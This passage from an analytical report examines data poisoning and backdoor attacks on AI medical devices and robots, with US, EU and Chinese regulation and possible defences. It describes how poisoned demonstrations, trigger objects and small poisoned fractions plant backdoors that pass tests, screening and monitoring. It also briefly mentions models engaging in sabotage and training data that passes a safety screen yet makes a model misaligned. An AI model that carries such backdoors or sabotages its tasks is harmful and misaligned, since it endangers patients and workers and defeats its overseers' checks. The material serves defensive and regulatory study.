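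Comparing every version with the original model limits how much sensitivity can decline over successive updates. If the original's sensitivity is 95% and every version must stay within 1% of that figure, the minimum is always 94.05%. A second update that lost another 1% would fail, at about 93.1%. This comparison doesn't stop a backdoor, because the poisoned model can match the original on every clean test image.

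In the December 2024 edition, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. A plan that compared each version only with the one before would not meet this recommendation, which isn't legally binding. In one example, a manufacturer wants to retrain a hospital monitor to reduce false alarms about patients becoming unstable, and has to keep its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the August 2025 edition also uses the example of retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms.

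In the summary of the Fibresolve plan that accompanies FDA's clearance letter, IMVARIA mentions a comparison with "the prior version". For version 2, that is the original. Version 3 would be compared with version 2 instead, so ten points could be lost at each step, though the fixed floors should prevent that.

If a 510(k) submission relies on an older device that has a change plan, the comparison is with the version of that device from before any planned changes. An updated version can be used for the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

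### Automatic, local and frequent updates

American rules don't forbid a device that learns in use. Brown and Szewczyk explain that under the August 2025 guidance, a plan can cover updates that software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The company must specify which kinds it wants and how often they will happen. In the 2024 edition, FDA described update frequencies ranging from once a year or less to continuous.

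FDA was cautious about automatic updates. It wrote that they add complexity, that it would "consider" plans for them, and that setting boundaries might make a manufacturer's plan more acceptable. For the heart monitor, a boundary could keep the baseline within 5 beats per minute of a rate that a nurse has measured. The attack that raised the baseline from 70 to 80 would then stop at 75. But a patient whose resting rate really changed by 10 beats per minute would have a wrong baseline until a nurse measured it again. This drawback seems acceptable in a hospital, where nurses take pulses anyway, but more serious at home.

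Local updates keep a poisoned model from spreading beyond one hospital, but they also give the manufacturer many more models to test. Monthly updates at 200 hospitals would produce 2,400 new versions a year. A small hospital might have only 40 tumour patients to test on. One extra missed tumour would then change the measured sensitivity by 2.5 points, so the test would be too coarse for a 1% limit to mean much.

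### Planned changes in Europe and China

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes to other systems, so yearly retraining of the X-ray software can be exempt even if the software doesn't count as continuing to learn.

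The European exemption is more demanding than the American guidance in one respect. The provider's documents must explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, as it changes. Once Article 15 applies to medical devices, the provider's plan should therefore explain how each new version will resist poisoning. But the Act doesn't specify a baseline, a margin or a test, so a provider could propose comparing each version only with the previous one.

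This exemption may not cover a poisoned update. The provider planned the retraining but not the backdoor, which arguably puts the system in breach of Article 15. On that reading, the poisoned version is a substantial modification and needs a new assessment, but a provider unaware of the backdoor wouldn't know to request one.

The Commission's proposed reform of the device rules would also introduce change plans, but only for predictable changes. Although Freyer and colleagues criticise this limit, it helps security. A notified body can assess a plan to retrain on specified data and reach specified scores, but it is hard to see how it could assess a device that might learn anything.

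China bans learning in use. Under its rule for retrained devices, the test is whether there is a statistically significant difference from the last registered version. Because that baseline is fixed, a slow decline should eventually show up, but how soon depends heavily on the size of the test set. In the monthly example, with 400 tumour cases in each of two separate samples, the drop would typically become significant at the fourth update, when sensitivity is 91.3%. With only 100 cases in each, this would typically happen at the ninth update, when sensitivity is 86.8%.

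The Chinese ban would prevent the attack on the heart monitor's baseline and attacks on models that adapt to each batch of images. It would not prevent the technician's attack, because the manufacturer uses the technician's X-rays when it retrains the model.

### The case for locking a model

Locking a model makes it easier to secure, mainly because nobody can change its parameters by feeding it false data after sale. The model in use is also the one the company tested, so earlier test results still apply. Engineers can check its hash against the released file and restore it from a backup.

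The drawback of a locked model is that it doesn't adapt as medicine changes. For example, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) used to have a poor prognosis but now follows a more favourable course with newer drugs. A locked model trained on records from before those drugs would underestimate survival today and continue to do so. Diagnostic software can also lose accuracy when hospitals buy new scanners or start to treat different patients.

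These losses occur without an attacker and will probably affect far more products than poisoning does, so a permanent lock is a poor general solution. For most diagnostic software, occasional retraining with a fixed baseline and independent checks on new labels looks like a better compromise. Continuous learning is easier to justify when a device has to adapt to one person and firm limits can contain its mistakes, as with the iLet insulin software.

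### What monitoring could notice

American law doesn't generally require a company that uses the 510(k) route to submit a plan for monitoring its model's accuracy after sale, although FDA can require monitoring for particular types of device. In the December 2024 edition, FDA asks companies that want a change plan whether they have a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why not. This leaves a gap in the monitoring of locked models, which can also become less accurate.

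The methods for monitoring aren't settled either. On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. The EU's device rules go further by requiring every manufacturer to collect and analyse data about its devices after sale, but they don't prescribe how to look for a poisoned model.

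Whether monitoring would reveal a backdoor depends on how the company groups its results. Say the X-ray software's customers see 1,000 tumour patients a month, and the software normally misses 50 of them. If an attacker marks the X-rays of five patients a month, the number missed rises to about 55. That number normally varies by about 7 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

Suppose all five extra misses come from one hospital that sees 20 tumour patients a month. Its monthly misses rise from about one to about six, so a manufacturer that breaks down its results by hospital has a fair chance of noticing. But the manufacturer first has to find out which patients had tumours, and a missed tumour may not be found for months, until a later scan or biopsy.

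### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

FDA has asked whether more uncertainty about a device before sale could be acceptable if the manufacturer monitored the device robustly afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA raised the question in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026. The paper covers devices that generate text or other content, so it wouldn't apply to the X-ray software. It is not guidance, and FDA proposed no change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

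Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts parts of this approach. Current quality rules call for new checks after release when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device may change continuously, or drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks FDA may need new legal powers to impose the monitoring it has in mind, a question FDA deliberately left open. Lenz also notes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

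The monitoring methods in the discussion paper include repeating a benchmark at intervals and having clinicians review a sample of cases. A repeated benchmark would catch a slow decline if the questions and pass mark stayed the same, but it would miss a backdoor for the same reason the tests before sale did.

Reviewing real cases has one advantage over any test before sale, because an attacker has to use a backdoor's trigger to do harm and the trigger will therefore be somewhere in the real data. But if clinicians reviewed a random 1% of cases and the attacker used the trigger five times a month, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of those cases in a month and a 45% chance in a year. Even if they saw one, they might take it for an ordinary mistake. The attack would already have harmed patients by then, so relying on review after sale instead of tests before sale looks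 like a poor defense against poisoning unless the company also checks its training data before sale.

Covington reports that FDA asked in the discussion paper how device makers could detect and respond when another company updates the pretrained model their product depends on. Possible measures include contracts and technical controls. A device maker that isn't told about an update could sell a device with a model it hasn't tested.

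### When a manufacturer has to report a problem

Device reporting rules in the United States and the EU depend on how a device has affected, or might affect, patients, so suspected poisoning alone does not trigger them.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report information which reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If tests confirmed that the X-ray software misses marked tumours, the manufacturer should probably report a malfunction, even if it knew of no injured patient. A strange cluster of labels in the training data would probably not be enough to require a report.

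These rules are harder to apply to a gradual decline in performance. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, including claims on its label, or to perform as intended. Software with a stated sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss five tumours in 100, so one missed tumour doesn't establish a malfunction. A change plan can make a decline even harder to classify as a malfunction, because FDA recommends updating the label with each version's current performance. If the stated sensitivity were lowered from 95% to 84.2% as the software got worse, every version would still meet the claims on its label.

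FDA seems aware that some errors fall outside the reporting rules. In the 2024 edition, it asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that "do not meet the criteria for an adverse event". But FDA says in its January 2025 draft on AI devices that it isn't making recommendations on the reporting duties themselves.

Under a second American rule, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to tell FDA within 10 working days of starting. The rule would normally cover replacing a poisoned model at hospitals. If the company catches the poisoned X-rays before it releases a model trained on them, it has no correction to report.

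The EU's definition of an incident suits gradual decline better. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, an incident includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device on the market. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, to death or a serious decline in someone's health, and the manufacturer then usually has 15 days to report it. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies has to report it anyway. Manufacturers also have to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents if these could change the balance of benefit and risk. That could cover a model that gets slightly worse each month, but only if someone counts the incidents.

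The AI Act's own rule on serious incidents adds little here. As adopted in 2024, the rule applies to medical devices only for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

### No confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoning attack on a medical device on the market. The medical attacks described earlier were experiments or hypothetical scenarios. Microsoft's Tay was a real product but not a medical device.

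One explanation is that such attacks are rare. Few devices keep learning once they are in use, and a criminal who can get into a hospital's systems can make money faster by locking its files and demanding a ransom. Another is that people don't recognise or report them. A tumour missed because of a backdoor looks like any other missed tumour, and a company that catches poisoned data before release doesn't have to tell anyone.

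A small calculation shows how much the silence is worth. If the chance that any one poisoned device would come to light and be reported publicly is r, then the chance of hearing nothing about n poisoned devices is:

(1 − r)^n

With r at 80%, two poisoned devices would both stay hidden only 4% of the time, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that there are hardly any. With r at 5%, it would take 63 poisoned devices to make a lack of reports that unlikely, which is about 4% of the roughly 1,500 AI devices with US authorisation. Nobody has measured r. It is probably high for an attack that ruins a model's general accuracy, but it could easily be below 5% for a backdoor that someone uses a few times a year.

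## Autonomous robots and vehicles

Usually nobody reviews a robot's movement before it happens, whereas a doctor still looks at the X-ray image and may notice a tumour that the software missed. Robots also come under different laws. The FDA reviews a robot only if it is a medical device, and in July 2026 the EU exempted machinery from the direct application of Article 15 of the AI Act, which includes the duty to resist poisoning.

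### How robots learn

Many robots learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and movements, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reproduce those movements. In the notation used earlier, x is the images and the instruction, and y is what the person made the robot do, so whoever records a demonstration also supplies its label. In a false demonstration, the instruction might be to put a screw in the left-hand box while the arm in the recording drops it on the floor.

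*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers sometimes crowdsource demonstrations or get them from third parties, and that training includes no explicit check on what the recorded movements mean.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own task. *BadVLA* (2025) describes two routes for an attacker, the openly released model and an outside company that a developer pays to do the training. That company could change the training method as well as the data.

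Other robots learn by trial and error. A program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the robot's policy to maximize the total score. Early attempts could break a real robot, so developers usually train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot. An attacker could tamper with the scores or the simulator.

Fleet learning adds data from robots at work to the training data. If every robot contributes equally, one compromised robot supplies about 6% of the fleet's data in a fleet of 16, like the one Wang and colleagues used, and about 1% in a fleet of 96. Someone who only shares a room with a robot has less influence. They can change what the robot sees, but they can't change which movements are recorded as correct unless they can also fool software that judges success.

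### Why a movement is harder to review than a diagnosis

A part dropped from a height of one metre reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, so a supervisor with a stop button can't prevent the drop. A car at 108 km/h covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to react. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a committee of the surgeons' society SAGES, describes the same problem in surgery, where AI, unlike diagnostic tools, guides irreversible actions when there is no time to cross-check.

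The trigger for a robot's backdoor can also be a physical object. An attacker could set it off by leaving a particular object on the workbench, which takes no login or network connection, whereas using the backdoor in the X-ray software requires getting a mark into an image file. Zhang and colleagues used common workshop items as triggers, so a worker could set off a backdoor like theirs by accident.

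A robot's mistakes can be easier to notice than a medical AI's. People may not discover a missed tumour for months, but they can see a dropped screw straight away, and the robot may have recorded the moment. It is still hard to recognise poisoning as the cause, because robots also drop things when nobody has attacked them.

### Five poisoned demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues worked with two real commercial robot arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, which had to sort screws by colour or put items in their assigned places. They altered five recordings, 10% of the demonstrations, and trained the policy normally. When the trigger object was in view, the poisoned policy was meant to drop an item while lifting it.

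The attack worked in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger present, and the arms completed their task in 37 of 40 runs without it. The sample is small, with only ten runs for each combination of arm, task and trigger. The team also reports no score for an unpoisoned policy, so it is hard to say whether the poison reduced performance.

Even so, this is probably the most worrying of the robot experiments for a regulator, because the attacker controlled only five recordings. A contractor who recorded demonstrations for a manufacturer would have that much access. The number matters because a company that teaches an arm one factory task may collect only a few dozen demonstrations.

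### Hijacking a whole task

Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than making it drop an object, which takes only one wrong movement. The robot has to reach for the wrong object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. If an attack worked 60% of the time at each of the four stages, it would complete the task only 13% of the time (0.6^4). To complete it 78% of the time, the attack would have to work about 94% of the time at each stage.

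Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested an attack on four vision-language-action models in a simulator, using four sets of household-style tasks. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average. A triggered robot might pick up a cup when told to pick up a bowl. On a real arm, the attack worked in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%).

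The poisoned models also still performed their normal tasks well. Without the trigger, their average success rates were three to four percentage points below published scores for clean models. One model's rate fell from 97.1% to 93.2%. In an acceptance test of 100 attempts, that would mean about seven failures instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's parameters and runs the training. Their method stores what the model learns from clean and poisoned demonstrations in separate sets of parameters and merges them at the end, so that the clean data doesn't weaken the poison's effect. A supplier of pretrained models could carry out this attack, but a contractor who only records demonstrations could not.

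Two earlier attacks in the same tests are a better guide to what that contractor could achieve. They used a fixed trigger and ordinary training on mixed data, and with 1% poisoning they succeeded 8% to 18% of the time, depending on the model. More poison raised their success but often worsened normal performance. This looks different from the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which adding clean text made little difference. The reason may be that a long sequence of movements is much harder to teach than gibberish.

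One of those earlier attacks comes from *AttackVLA* (2025), a comparison of attacks on these models. *AttackVLA* argues that backdoors work better than evasion for an attacker who wants to cause a particular sequence of movements, because a poisoned model can learn new movements.

### From simulator to real robot

Some attacks are much less effective outside the simulator. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), researchers put backdoors into policies that steer a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, by poisoning 5% of the training data. On the real robot, one existing attack worked only 21.3% of the time. The robot used a laser scanner as well as a camera, and a trigger may reach only one of them. Extra sensors therefore give some protection, though the researchers also designed an attack for this situation.

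*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) examines how an attacker could use a simulator to plant a backdoor in a robot's policy. The researchers trained two policies in simulated copies of real rooms and planted the backdoor without tampering with the rewards. They then moved the policies to real Turtlebot2 and Fetch robots, where the trigger still caused harmful behaviour. For one robot, they compare the speeds recorded in one run with the trigger and one run without it. This shows that the backdoor can survive the move to a real robot, but not how often it would.

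In all of these experiments, the attacker poisoned a policy before deployment. The danger to fleets that keep learning after deployment is therefore an inference from these results and from the work on federated learning.

### What speed, force and stopping distance contain

Engineers rarely rely on a robot's task program to keep people safe. They add limits that apply whatever commands the program sends to the arm, and these limits work just as well against a poisoned policy.

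A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, which is ½mv² for a mass m moving at speed v. A 5-kilogram mass moving at 1 metre per second has 2.5 joules of energy. At 0.25 metres per second, a common limit when someone is setting up a robot by hand, it has 0.16 joules, a sixteenth as much. A force limit stops the arm when it presses too hard on something.

Another safeguard stops the arm before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the scanner has to trigger a stop when the person is closer than:

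d = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r is the robot arm's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the arm takes to stop, and b is the distance the arm travels while stopping. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.15 metres, d is 0.89 metres. Engineers then add a margin for measurement errors. The formula does not depend on what the policy has learned, so poisoning the policy does not make the arm stop less reliably.

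This protection works only if the arm is harmless once it has stopped, and if the scanner and stop circuit are independent of the learned model. Most factory arms are harmless when stopped, but a car in the fast lane is not, nor is a two-legged robot that falls over without power. If a manufacturer replaces the laser scanner with a camera system that learns to recognise people, an attacker could defeat the safeguard by poisoning that system.

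Physical limits also do not prevent many kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety filters can accept a malicious movement that stays within the limits on position, torque and force. A poisoned robot arm could smoothly drop a workpiece, put an item in the wrong container or fit a battery into a product the wrong way round, which might injure someone months later and far from the factory.

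The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is mostly about these physical protections. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only for security problems that could affect a robot's safety. A manufacturer that followed it would have to consider whether an attacker could switch off the scanner or raise the speed limit, but wouldn't have to show where its training demonstrations came from, so the standard hardly covers training data. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

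### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers industrial robots and many other machines, and several of its safety requirements are relevant to poisoning attacks.

Under the heading "protection against corruption", manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to a machine's safety and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A safety model's parameters clearly count as critical. It is less clear that the demonstrations used to train the model do, because they stay on the manufacturer's computers. If they don't count, a poisoned model could reach the machine unaltered, and the machine would log it as a legitimate update.

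The requirement for control systems is broader, because they have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. Researchers have published poisoning attacks on real industrial robot arms, so a manufacturer would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. But the requirement is about danger to people, so it doesn't cover an attack that only loses the factory money, such as one that makes an arm put screws in the wrong box.

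The regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which it doesn't define. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. The limits of its safety functions must stay fixed where a change could create a hazard, even while it learns. This last rule would stop an attacker from gradually teaching a robot to approach people faster.

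Most manufacturers can assess their own machines. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A learned camera system that replaces a laser scanner would need one if it kept adapting, but a learned policy that only picks up screws would not, as long as something else keeps people safe. This is a sensible way to prevent injuries, but an outside assessor might never examine the part of the robot that is easiest to poison.

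### The change of July 2026

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would have applied its high-risk duties, including the Article 15 duty to resist data poisoning, directly to AI safety components in machinery. The European Union changed this in its July 2026 amendment by moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the Act's Annex I. According to Cuatrecasas, only Article 6(1), the new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, so Article 15 doesn't.

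In exchange, the Commission must write equivalent rules. Under the amended text, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, it "shall adopt" delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers in an existing law) that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 as the last day for adopting the delegated acts, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) gives it as the day they start to apply. The difference could matter because Parliament and the Council normally get two months to object to a delegated act, so acts adopted on 2 August couldn't apply before October.

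The case for the change is that it spares manufacturers from following two overlapping laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) says a related mechanism for medical devices, toys and lifts aims to avoid duplicate obligations, and the same argument applies to machinery. A robot maker already has to consider corrupted software, malicious third parties and learning machines under one law, and could deal with poisoned data in the same file.

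The objection is that robots will go on sale from January 2027 under a law that doesn't mention data poisoning, and manufacturers won't know the replacement rules until the Commission writes them. Those rules could copy Article 15(5) almost word for word or be vaguer.

This interval results from the amendment's postponement. Under the postponement, Article 15 wouldn't have applied to machinery before August 2028 even if the amendment hadn't moved machinery to Section B. The move starts to matter in August 2028, if the delegated acts are late or weak.

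In the meantime, other laws apply besides the Machinery Regulation. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover most connected robots from December 2027. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Someone injured by a poisoned robot could therefore claim compensation, but the directive doesn't specify what manufacturers should test before sale. Cuatrecasas adds that manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until the machinery rules or the standards for them are ready. The draft European standard with tests for poisoning could help once it is finished.

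### Cars and lorries

Road vehicles have been in Section B since the EU adopted the AI Act, so Article 15 has never been due to apply to them directly. Their security rules come mainly from two United Nations regulations, which the EU, the UK, Japan and others apply when approving new vehicle models.

UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to have a system for managing cybersecurity through development, production and use, and to show that it has dealt with the risks to each type of vehicle. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes staff abusing their access to the servers that support vehicles, tampering with updates, and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. An approval authority could connect each of these to poisoning. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting a vehicle's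 electrical and electronic components, and training data is stored on a developer's computers. The regulation therefore covers that data only if the manufacturer or the authority chooses to treat its poisoning as a risk to the vehicle.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, which it defines to include changes to configuration parameters, so a retrained driving model should count. The manufacturer has to protect the update from tampering, record which version each vehicle has and check whether the change affects anything an authority approved. These requirements apply to the finished model, not to the data used to train it. A poisoned model could meet all three, because it comes from the manufacturer and does the same job as the old one.

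ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers the whole life of a training dataset, from deciding what it should contain to checking and maintaining it. But it addresses safety failures that come from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, so a team could follow it carefully and still treat every false label as an accident. It is also voluntary. A manufacturer would do best to combine ISO/PAS 8800's checks on data with Regulation 155's assumption that somebody may be trying to cause harm.

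### Oversight in the United States

American regulators don't approve cars or factory robots before sale. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A backdoor in a driving model would probably count as a safety defect, but someone would have to discover it before the agency could order a recall. The agency's 2022 advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

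For factory robots, the main federal duty falls on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Employers usually can't inspect the demonstrations that taught a robot its job, but they can install a fence or a scanner, so this duty also relies on physical limits.

Surgical robots are the exception because they are medical devices. FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. In September 2026, FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. Its topics include system delays, control of the instruments' movement and position, software, wireless technology and cybersecurity, according to Kelly's (2026) *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*.

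The draft covers robots that a practitioner directly controls or supervises. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) reports that the draft excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although FDA says some of the draft's advice may be relevant to them. Poisoning is a greater danger in the excluded autonomous robots, because a poisoned policy can do little when a surgeon moves every instrument by hand, but can do more as the robot makes more of the movements itself.

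An internet-capable surgical robot has to meet Section 524B, and FDA's unfinished draft on AI devices, which names data poisoning, would cover the robot's learned software. But neither was written for robots that cut tissue. Guzman and colleagues give the example of a system that wrongly guides a surgeon to cut the bile duct. A force limit wouldn't prevent this, because cutting the bile duct takes no more force than cutting the right tissue. They want autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo extensive cybersecurity assessment and have automatic shutdown triggers. Shutdown is a weaker safeguard in surgery than in a factory, because the robot may stop mid-operation.

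FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. According to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the workshop was meant to help the agency weigh the robots' benefits and risks. FDA will therefore probably not issue guidance on them soon. Development is moving faster, with a federal health research agency, ARPA-H, offering up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels, according to Medmarc.

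Taylor reports that FDA has made finishing the September draft a priority for fiscal year 2027. The security section may shrink before then, because industry and patient groups have asked FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and align the draft with the agency's other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

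## What defences can show a regulator

Suppose a reviewer asks the maker of the X-ray software to show that nobody has poisoned next year's version. A good test score, a matching hash and a clean penetration test won't be enough. The company could offer other evidence, but most of it covers only some kinds of attacker, and the strongest is expensive to produce.

### Records of where the data came from

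A data-origin record lists who supplied an X-ray, when it arrived, who made the diagnosis and which versions of the model trained on it. These records are fairly easy to create for new data but often impossible to reconstruct for old archives. A reviewer could use them to check whether any one person could both supply 250 images and choose their labels.

Origin records can't show whether a diagnosis is true. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, for a total of $20,000 to $200,000. They know of no precedent and have low confidence in the scenario. In such an attack, every origin record would be accurate, because real staff would have recorded real visits, but the resulting diagnoses could be false.

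### Why screening isn't proof

A screening program looks for unusual records and removes them before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that got past several common types of screening, including detectors that measure how far a record is from its nearest neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. Many older attacks failed against the same detectors, so screening does stop attackers who haven't planned for it. An ordinary accuracy test would also have revealed the 24% error rate.

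*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that these detectors assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones, which is a weakness because an attacker can design records that don't. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A dataset that passes may be clean, or the attacker may have practised against a similar screen. Testing each batch separately doesn't solve this, since poison that has little effect alone can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data, as Clarke and colleagues found.

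Screening also produces false alarms. Suppose a program catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 250 of a million X-rays are poisoned, it flags 225 poisoned images and about 10,000 clean ones. If the company deletes every flagged image, the 25 poisoned ones that remain are probably too few to plant a backdoor, but the company also loses about 10,000 clean images. If a radiologist rechecked the flagged images instead, at 100 a day, the work would take about five months. A reviewer should ask for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, measured in a test where the company planted the poison itself.

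### Scanning the model and tracing its mistakes

A backdoor scanner examines the finished model and doesn't require the training data, so a manufacturer could scan a pretrained component from a supplier. Many scanners search for a small pattern that pushes a wide range of images towards the same answer. If adding one 4-by-4 block makes the model label nearly every tumour image "healthy", the model probably has a backdoor. But a scanner can miss a trigger of a kind its designers didn't expect. The two standard tools that Jin and colleagues tried missed the dormant backdoor in all five encoders.

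Few detection results include a useful false alarm rate. In a test by Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that engaged in overt sabotage and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only five models tested, this perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false alarm rate as high as 78%. Overt sabotage is also easier to find than a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger.

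Afdideh and colleagues ran a larger test of a drift detector, using 100 batches of patients from the hospital it was calibrated on and 100 from a different hospital. The detector raised no false alarms on the first hospital's batches, and it caught every batch from the other hospital when batches had at least 500 patients. This is a good result for detecting a change in patients, but it is not evidence about poisoning, because the detector compares only patients' measurements, which an attacker who falsifies labels does not change.

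Influence tracing starts from a known mistake, such as a tumour that the software missed, and estimates how much each training record contributed to it:

influence of a record = loss on the missed case with that record − loss without it

An exact answer would require retraining the model once for every record. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut that estimates the effect of removing a record without retraining. It is fast but can be inaccurate for neural networks. Another problem is that removing one marked X-ray may change little while 249 others train the model to do the same thing. Still, if the highest-ranked images all had the same mark and came from one login, investigators would have strong evidence. Tracing is therefore more useful after an incident than before sale.

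### Test sets and small groups

A protected test set is one that nobody who supplies training data or builds the model can see or change. It gives a reviewer trustworthy evidence about general accuracy, and the main burden is collecting and guarding the cases. However, it may contain very few of the patients an attacker has targeted.

Suppose the attacker wants the software to miss tumours in a group that makes up 0.5% of patients. A test set of 1,000 tumour patients contains about five of them. If the software misses 40% of tumours in this group instead of the usual 5%, its overall sensitivity falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. It has an 8% chance of missing none of the five. Even if it misses two, the true miss rate for the group could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Afdideh and colleagues kept a separate sepsis test set of 4,067 patients. A group of this size would have about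 20 members in it, and only some of them would have sepsis.

A random sample would need 20,000 tumour patients to include 100 from the group. Recruiting 100 such patients deliberately would be cheaper, but the tester has to know which group to choose. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, taken three at a time, define 960 groups. If the company tested each one with a 5% false alarm rate, about 48 would look suspicious by chance.

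### Running the new version beside the old one

The company could delay the release and run the new version in the background while doctors continue to see only the old version's answers. A reviewer would get a list of real cases on which the two versions disagree. The two versions of Fibresolve gave different answers for 3.3% of patients. At that rate, X-ray software that reads 20,000 images a month would produce 660 disagreements a month to review.

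If the technician used the trigger during this period, those cases should be on the list, because the old version would find the tumour and the new one would miss it. But a technician who knew about the delay could wait until it ended. The company would then have to keep the old version running after the release too, which would roughly double its computing.

This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that both versions inherited from the same pretrained component. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from different vendors too, because one attacker is unlikely to have poisoned them all. They would look for unusual patterns of disagreement, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients. Nobody has validated their system, and they don't know how many alerts it would produce or what it would cost to run. Radiologists disagree with each other on about 3% to 5% of cases, so the system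 would have to distinguish an attack from ordinary disagreement.

### A guarantee from fifty votes

Certified defences offer something stronger, a mathematical guarantee that a given number of poisoned records can't change an answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one that is simple enough to work through by hand:

1. The company splits the training data into 50 parts by a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. An image whose pixels add up to 1,234,567 has a remainder of 17, so it goes into part 17.
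2. The company trains a separate model on each part.
3. All 50 models judge each new X-ray, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The rule that sorts images into parts has to depend only on the image itself. If the company sorted images by order of arrival, one extra image could push every later one into a different part. The company also has to ensure that training on the same data always produces the same model. Adding or removing one image then affects only one part and the model trained on it, so it changes at most one vote.

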